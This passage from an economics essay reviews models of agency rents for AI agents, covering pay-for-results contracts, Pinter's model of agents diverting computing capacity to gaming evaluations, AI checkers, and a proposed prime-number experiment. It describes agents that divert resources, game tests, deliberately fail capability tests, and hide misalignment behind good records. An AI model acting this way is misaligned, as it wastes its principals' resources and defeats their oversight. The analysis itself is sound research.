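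The alternative is to pay for results. In the contracts that Saig and colleagues study, the customer starts with a free, rough check, such as the length of the answer. Depending on what she finds, she may pay for a closer inspection, and the company's payment can depend on everything she has learned. Let *T* be the average payment when the company runs a given model, *c* the company's cost, *R* the average value of the answer and *D* the customer's average spending on inspection. The company's rent is *T* − *c*, and the customer gains

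*R* − *T* − *D*

She chooses the contract, knowing that the company will run whichever model gives it the largest *T* − *c*.

On AlpacaEval, her best contract is to inspect only answers shorter than 250 characters, at a cost of 30 cents for a human comparison. She pays the company 47 cents if a short answer wins the comparison and 3 cents for any long answer. The company then runs GPT-4o, which writes short answers 11% of the time and wins 46% of those comparisons. In cents, its average payment is

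0.11 × 0.46 × 47 + 0.89 × 3 ≈ 5

The company keeps a rent of about 4.6 cents after covering its cost of about half a cent. The customer spends another 3.3 cents on inspections and gains about $1.00. The rent is ten times what the answer cost to produce but only about 4% of the surplus, so whether it is modest depends on the comparison.

In this case, inspection benefits the customer and also raises the company's rent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the third model in the comparison, writes short answers 21% of the time and GPT-4o mini 10% of the time. GPT-4o's 11% lies between them, so whatever the customer pays for short and long answers, one of the two cheaper models will bring the company at least as much as GPT-4o. Without inspection, she therefore cannot make the company run GPT-4o. Her best option is to pay almost nothing for GPT-4o mini, which gives her about 88 cents and the company almost no rent.

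Inspection can also drive the rent to zero. Saig and colleagues give an example in which a good model costs the company 1 and produces 2 for the customer, and an inspection that costs 1 reveals which model the company ran. The customer pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, so she gains nothing, and the company gains nothing because its payment only covers its cost. The inspection uses up the entire surplus of 1 that the good model would have created, so the agency loss is as large as it can be even though the rent is zero.

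Their second data set, part of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, contains 500 reports of software bugs. GPT-5 fixed 65% of them at a cost of 140, and GPT-5 mini fixed 59.8% for 18. Suppose the customer wants GPT-5 and pays only if the company's system fixes one bug chosen at random. The two models are so hard to tell apart on one bug that the bonus has to be about 2,355, and the company's rent is about 1,390, again ten times its cost. If she instead pays only when the system fixes ten bugs out of ten, the rent falls to about 76, but the bonus rises to about 16,000 and a company that uses GPT-5 receives it only 1.3% of the time. Saig and colleagues likewise found that the company's rent generally fell as the number of tests grew, although it jumped when the best inspection policy changed.

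Very rare and very large payments are also a problem in the theory. A customer who can commit to inspecting at random can always do better by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment, so no contract is optimal. Saig and colleagues rule this out by assuming either that the customer cannot commit to how often she will inspect or that inspection can only lower the payment.

Sreenivas and Larson let the company choose how many tokens to use as well as which model to run. After some number of start-up tokens that produce nothing, a model that uses *x* more tokens answers a percentage of questions correctly equal to

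*M*(1 − *e*^(−*kx*))

where *M* is the most it can achieve and *k* is how quickly it gets there. The customer pays the company a share *s* of the value of correct answers. If a token costs *c*, measured in percentage points of accuracy, let *τ* = *c* / (*Mk*), the smallest share at which it is worth using any tokens after the start-up. The company stops when another token would cost as much as its share of the extra accuracy, so it uses (1/*k*) ln(*s*/*τ*) tokens, and its rent is

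*M*[*s* − *τ* − *τ* ln(*s*/*τ*)] − (cost of start-up tokens)

If the company had only one model, the customer would do best to offer a share of √*τ*. With two models, she may have to offer more. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the formula to two small Llama models on mathematics problems, where the smaller can reach 50% accuracy and the larger 82%, and set the larger model's cost per token at four times the smaller's. The customer would like to offer 23% for the larger model, but the company prefers the smaller one until the share reaches about 37%. Offering that share leaves the customer with about 45 points of accuracy, compared with 37 points if she settles for the smaller model. The company's rent is about 14 points, and the agency loss is about 3.

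In simulations, a learning program switched models at 41%, fairly close to the prediction. Sreenivas and Larson had given it the general form of the company's payoff but not the fitted numbers. This result supports the account of how the company would behave, but the 14 points do not estimate anyone's rent, because Sreenivas and Larson chose the token costs to give the company a reason to switch.

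Both models assume that the customer dictates the contract, though Saig and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies now mostly set the terms. Both models also assume that the customer knows everything the company could do, but a company paid partly for long answers might retrain its model to write longer ones, which would be a new action that the contract didn't account for.

### A model of an agent with its own project

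Companies want money, so it is clear why payment would affect what they do. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) caution in *Teaming Up with AI* that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear than a person's and depends on how developers trained it. They add that the provider's interests matter too. Pinter (2026) avoids this problem in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* by assuming what the agent wants.

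His economy consists of many small, identical firms. Each gives an AI agent a fixed computing capacity *A*. The agent devotes *a* of it to the firm's work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task, such as getting a high score on an evaluation without solving the intended problem. The owner knows what the agent values, but she can neither enforce the split nor change the agent's reward. After the agent has chosen, she hires workers. The agent maximises

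*m* × profit + *ψ* ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Here *m* is the fraction of profit that owners can expect to keep after a possible disaster, *ψ* is how much the agent cares about the unauthorised task, and *b*₀ governs how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. The agent diverts capacity until the last unit adds as much to its score as it takes away from expected profit:

*ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*) = *m* × (profit from one more unit of useful capacity)

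With a fixed number of workers in the economy, output is *Ta*^*γ*, where *T* reflects productivity and the size of the workforce, and *γ* is the percentage by which output rises when useful capacity rises by 1%. Once wages have adjusted, one more unit of useful capacity is worth *γTa*^(*γ*−1) to a firm. Setting *b* to zero and *m* to one gives the condition under which nobody diverts anything:

*ψ* ≤ *γTb*₀*A*^(*γ*−1)

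In Pinter's main example, *A* and *T* are 1, *γ* is 0.2 and *b*₀ is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.02. An agent just below it is misaligned but behaves perfectly, because even the first unit of diversion would cost more profit than the score is worth to it. Its record looks the same as that of an agent with no interest in the task, but it would start diverting if the firm's work became less profitable. Giving every firm more capacity can have the same effect. Doubling *A* lowers the threshold by 43%, because the extra capacity is less useful.

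Above the threshold, markets still restrain diversion. In one example, agents everywhere halve their useful work. Useful capacity becomes scarcer, so another unit would add 59% more to a firm's profit even if wages stayed the same. But firms with less useful capacity also want fewer workers, so wages fall by 13%, which raises the increase to 74%. Each agent then has more reason to return to its firm's work, mostly because useful capacity is scarcer and partly because wages are lower.

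Shared risk works against this. Pinter assumes that diversion can cause a disaster that hits every firm, with probability 1 − *e*^(−*ξX*), where *X* is total diversion. An agent that expects others to divert a lot expects its firm to lose most of its profit. Useful work then seems less worthwhile, but the score is worth as much as before, so the agent diverts more. Expectations of widespread diversion can therefore be self-fulfilling.

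Pinter's example sets *ψ* at 0.023 and *ξ* at 5, and the disaster destroys 99% of output. Without the disaster, agents would divert 1.4% of capacity. With it, expectations are correct at three levels of diversion, about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. The table gives the consequences of each level, calculated from his formulas. Output would be 1 if nobody diverted anything.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any disaster | Chance of disaster | Average income left for people |
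|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.99 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 35% | 0.92 | 83% | 0.16 |
| 87% | 0.66 | 99% | 0.015 |

If agents expect slightly more or less diversion than the 3% or 87% in the table, repeatedly revising their expectations brings them back to that level. Near 35%, the same process makes small errors grow. Pinter does not model how an economy would move from one level to another.

The example shows that three equilibria are possible, but only with an extreme risk. Even in the best one, people face a 14% chance of losing almost everything. Pinter proves that there can be only one equilibrium if the risk is small enough. The feedback also occurs only if the disaster cuts profits by a larger proportion than it cuts the agent's score. A score that ignores disasters is plausible for an agent that wants to pass tests. It seems less plausible for the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story,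 because a disaster that destroyed 99% of output would presumably destroy much of their computing power too.

If the risk were that high, making agents care less about the unauthorised task might not be enough. When *ψ* is between about 0.0167 and 0.02, the economy could have either no diversion or high diversion. The high-diversion outcome disappears only when *ψ* is below about 0.0167, and it is the only possible outcome when *ψ* is above about 0.027.

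In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that lowers *ψ*. Verification makes a firm's agent more useful, but when all firms verify more, they compete for workers and push wages up, which partly undoes the effect. Pinter finds that people would gain if firms shifted a little spending from computing capacity to verification, though spending more on verification alone would not always help.

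In another variation, AI takes over more of the work that people used to do. When labour's share of output falls from 65% to 55%, diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because there is more useful work for the agent's capacity to do. Output rises by 5%, but wages fall by 11%. More capable AI diverts less in this variation, but the amount of capacity is held fixed. Firms might respond by installing more, which would push diversion up again.

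### Parameter values from language models

The 3% is an illustration, and Pinter asked language models for more realistic numbers. He collected twelve assessments, three each from recent versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. For an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year, he asked how strongly an agent would value the unauthorised score, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after a disaster.

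The models' central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Every set of central answers gives a single equilibrium. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These are guesses, since none of the language models observed a firm or an agent. Most first gave the share of capacity that agents would divert if there were no disasters, so, as Pinter says, the low diversion in the results largely reflects his inputs. For example, one answer of 2% becomes 2.011% after the calculation. The language models also used "diversion" differently. Some applied it to agents manipulating tests inside one firm, and others to interference with systems that many firms share. Pinter also had to choose other values himself, including *γ* and the scale *b*₀.

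The less central answers imply much worse outcomes. Of the 36 scenarios the models supplied, two imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also build a case with three equilibria from values within the range one response gave. He suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity agents divert and how their choices respond to reward rules and prices.

### Diversion, rent and loss

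Diverted capacity is a poor measure of rent even in this model. In the exercise with language models, *γ* is 0.1, so diverting 6.6% of capacity reduces output by only about 0.7%. The agent's gain differs from both figures. Pinter's agent cannot decline the job, so the model has no outside option from which to measure a rent. But the agent trades off its score against expected profit, so we can express the score as the amount of expected profit the agent would give up for it.

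In the example with three equilibria, the score is worth 0.006 to the agent when it diverts 3% of capacity, 0.035 at 35% and 0.052 at 87%. Compared with an economy without diversion, people's average income falls by 0.14, 0.84 and 0.985 respectively. If we count the score as the agent's rent, the rent is about a twentieth of what people lose in all three equilibria. Someone who measured only the rent in the worst equilibrium would find that AI agents had taken the equivalent of 5% of normal output, although people had lost nearly all their income.

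The agent also cannot spend a test score. If the formula instead gave the value of computing time for the agent's own project, the algebra would be the same and the diversion would be a rent in Christiano's sense. The model would still leave out what the agent does with the results. Pinter has a version that runs over many periods, but in it only people save, and the agents never own anything. After a disaster that destroys 20% of income, people can afford 20% less computing capacity. Diversion falls, and the chance of another disaster drops from 4.9% to 3.0%, then climbs back as people rebuild.

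### Rents for those who can check the work

Some of the gain from delegating to AI may go to neither the system nor its developer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating measurable work is falling fast, while verifying that work is limited by human time. They expect competition to push the price of such work towards the cost of computing. Rents would move to whatever stays scarce, such as reliable data for checking results, proof of an output's origin, and firms willing to insure the outcome.

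In the numerical example, an audit that exposes half of all successes by shirkers lowers the agent's rent from 10 to 3.3. If only one firm can carry out such audits, it can charge the principal almost 6.7. Most of the agent's rent then goes to the auditor, and the principal is hardly better off. If many auditors competed, she would keep the saving, minus what the audits cost to carry out.

An auditor could charge at most what hidden actions cost the principal, which is the agent's rent plus the agency loss. This maximum can be far more than the rent when the agent has a trick the principal has never thought of. In the earlier example, the trick brought the agent 20.5, but learning about it was worth 62.5 to the principal, plus the harm the trick did. But a principal who doesn't suspect a trick won't pay anyone to look for it, so people may buy the least verification in the cases where it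 is most valuable.

Catalini and colleagues think that firms will often find it profitable to deploy systems they cannot verify, since the firm gets the benefit and others share the risk. They also expect verifiers to become scarcer, because people learn to check work by first doing the routine version of it, and AI takes over that routine work. They warn that an AI used to check another AI may have the same blind spots. These arguments address who will receive rents but do not estimate how large the rents of AI agents will be.

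### What a model would need

No model yet has all the features needed to resolve the dispute between Hanson and his critics. Some of these features are spread across several models, and the rest are missing from all of them.

| Feature | Saig and colleagues | Sreenivas and Larson | Pinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent values resources for itself | Yes, but the agent is a company | Yes, but the agent is a company | Partly; it values a score |
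| Actions the principal does not know of | No | No | No |
| Monitoring that changes with capability | No | No | No, though owners can buy more |
| Copies that compete for the same job | No | No | No; identical agents affect one another through wages and risk |
| Agent's gains last from one period to the next | No | No | No; only people save |
| Measured quantities | Success rates and list prices | Accuracy, but not costs | No |

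The agent in a model should value something it can use later, such as computing time. Su's design for personal assistants comes closer to this than Pinter's model because its assistants can earn credit for future computation. However, the design is a proposal for paying assistants and doesn't predict what they would take.

A model that leaves out unknown actions assumes that the rent stays under its ceiling. Carroll's model includes these actions, and Saig and colleagues suggest extending his approach to contracts with inspection. That extension would be useful, but it wouldn't determine how much harm an unknown action could do, which Carroll's method needs as an input.

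Monitoring matters because the agent and the checks on it may improve together. Suppose a better agent can get shirked work past a first review 60% of the time instead of 40%, while honest work still passes 80% of the time. If an AI checker then catches half of the shirked work that passes, the agent's rent falls from 10 to 6. If it catches only a quarter, the rent rises from 10 to 12.9. Whether capability raises or lowers the rent therefore depends on how quickly checking improves relative to the agent, which the contract models leave out. Catalini and colleagues expect checking to fall behind. Bergemann, Koh and Morris cover the further problem of an agent that fails a capability test on purpose.

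Copies of an AI agent could compete for a job, check one another or act together. Pinter models the last case by letting one controller direct the agents of many firms. A large controller knows that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, which makes diversion cheaper. Without the disaster in his main example, a single controller of every agent diverts 7.9% of capacity, compared with 1.4% for independent agents. But a single controller also bears the whole effect of diversion on the risk to profits, so with the disaster restored it diverts nothing. Coordination among AI agents can therefore do harm or good, depending on whether they care about what the disaster would destroy, and Pinter assumes that his agents care about profits.

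The agents' aims could also change over longer periods. Pinter keeps *ψ* fixed, and contrasts this with two papers in which selection acts on AI systems' aims. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2025) models AI as software that propagates itself, and Chassang (2026) asks whether alignment survives in populations of interacting agents. If systems that keep more resources also leave more copies, a small *ψ* could become large over time. But customers could push *ψ* down by dropping systems that waste their money. Models of selection can help explain how rents would grow or shrink, but the starting value has to come from another source.

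### An experiment that would estimate a rent

Researchers could measure an agency rent directly if they controlled what the agent wants and what it gets without the job. Suppose they train a language model to value a harmless side project, such as finding large prime numbers. They then offer it tasks, each with ten hours of computing time supplied by a principal. If the agent declines a task, it gets no computing time. A meter records how the agent uses every hour. Half of the principals, chosen at random, see the meter, and the other half see only whether the task succeeded.

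Suppose again that proper work succeeds 80% of the time and neglected work 40%, and that success is worth 100 hours to the principal. She can offer a bonus of *w* hours for the agent to use as it likes. Without the meter, an agent that works gets 0.8*w* hours on average for its primes, and one that diverts the ten hours gets 10 + 0.4*w*. The smallest bonus that makes working at least as good for the agent is 25 hours, which gives it 20 hours on average. With the meter, she can make the job conditional on proper use of the ten hours and offer no bonus. The predicted rent is therefore 20 hours per task. In the original example it was 10, because the agent gave up something of its own to do the work. Here it works with the principal's resources and gives up nothing it would have had without the job.

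The estimate is the difference between the two groups in the hours agents spend on primes, counting both bonuses and diverted time. At the predicted bonus, the agent's earnings vary by about 10 hours from task to task, so 400 independent tasks in each group would be enough to estimate the average in the group without the meter to within about an hour. If agents get much more than 20 hours, the records will show whether principals were too generous or agents found something the principals had overlooked. Repeating the experiment with a more capable agent and the same principals would address the question on which Hanson found almost no research.

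Because the researchers plant the agent's aim, the result would not measure how often ordinary training produces such an aim. They could run the same tasks with models that nobody had trained to like prime numbers. These models would still waste some hours through mistakes and inefficiency, but there is no obvious reason for that waste to increase when the principal cannot see the meter.
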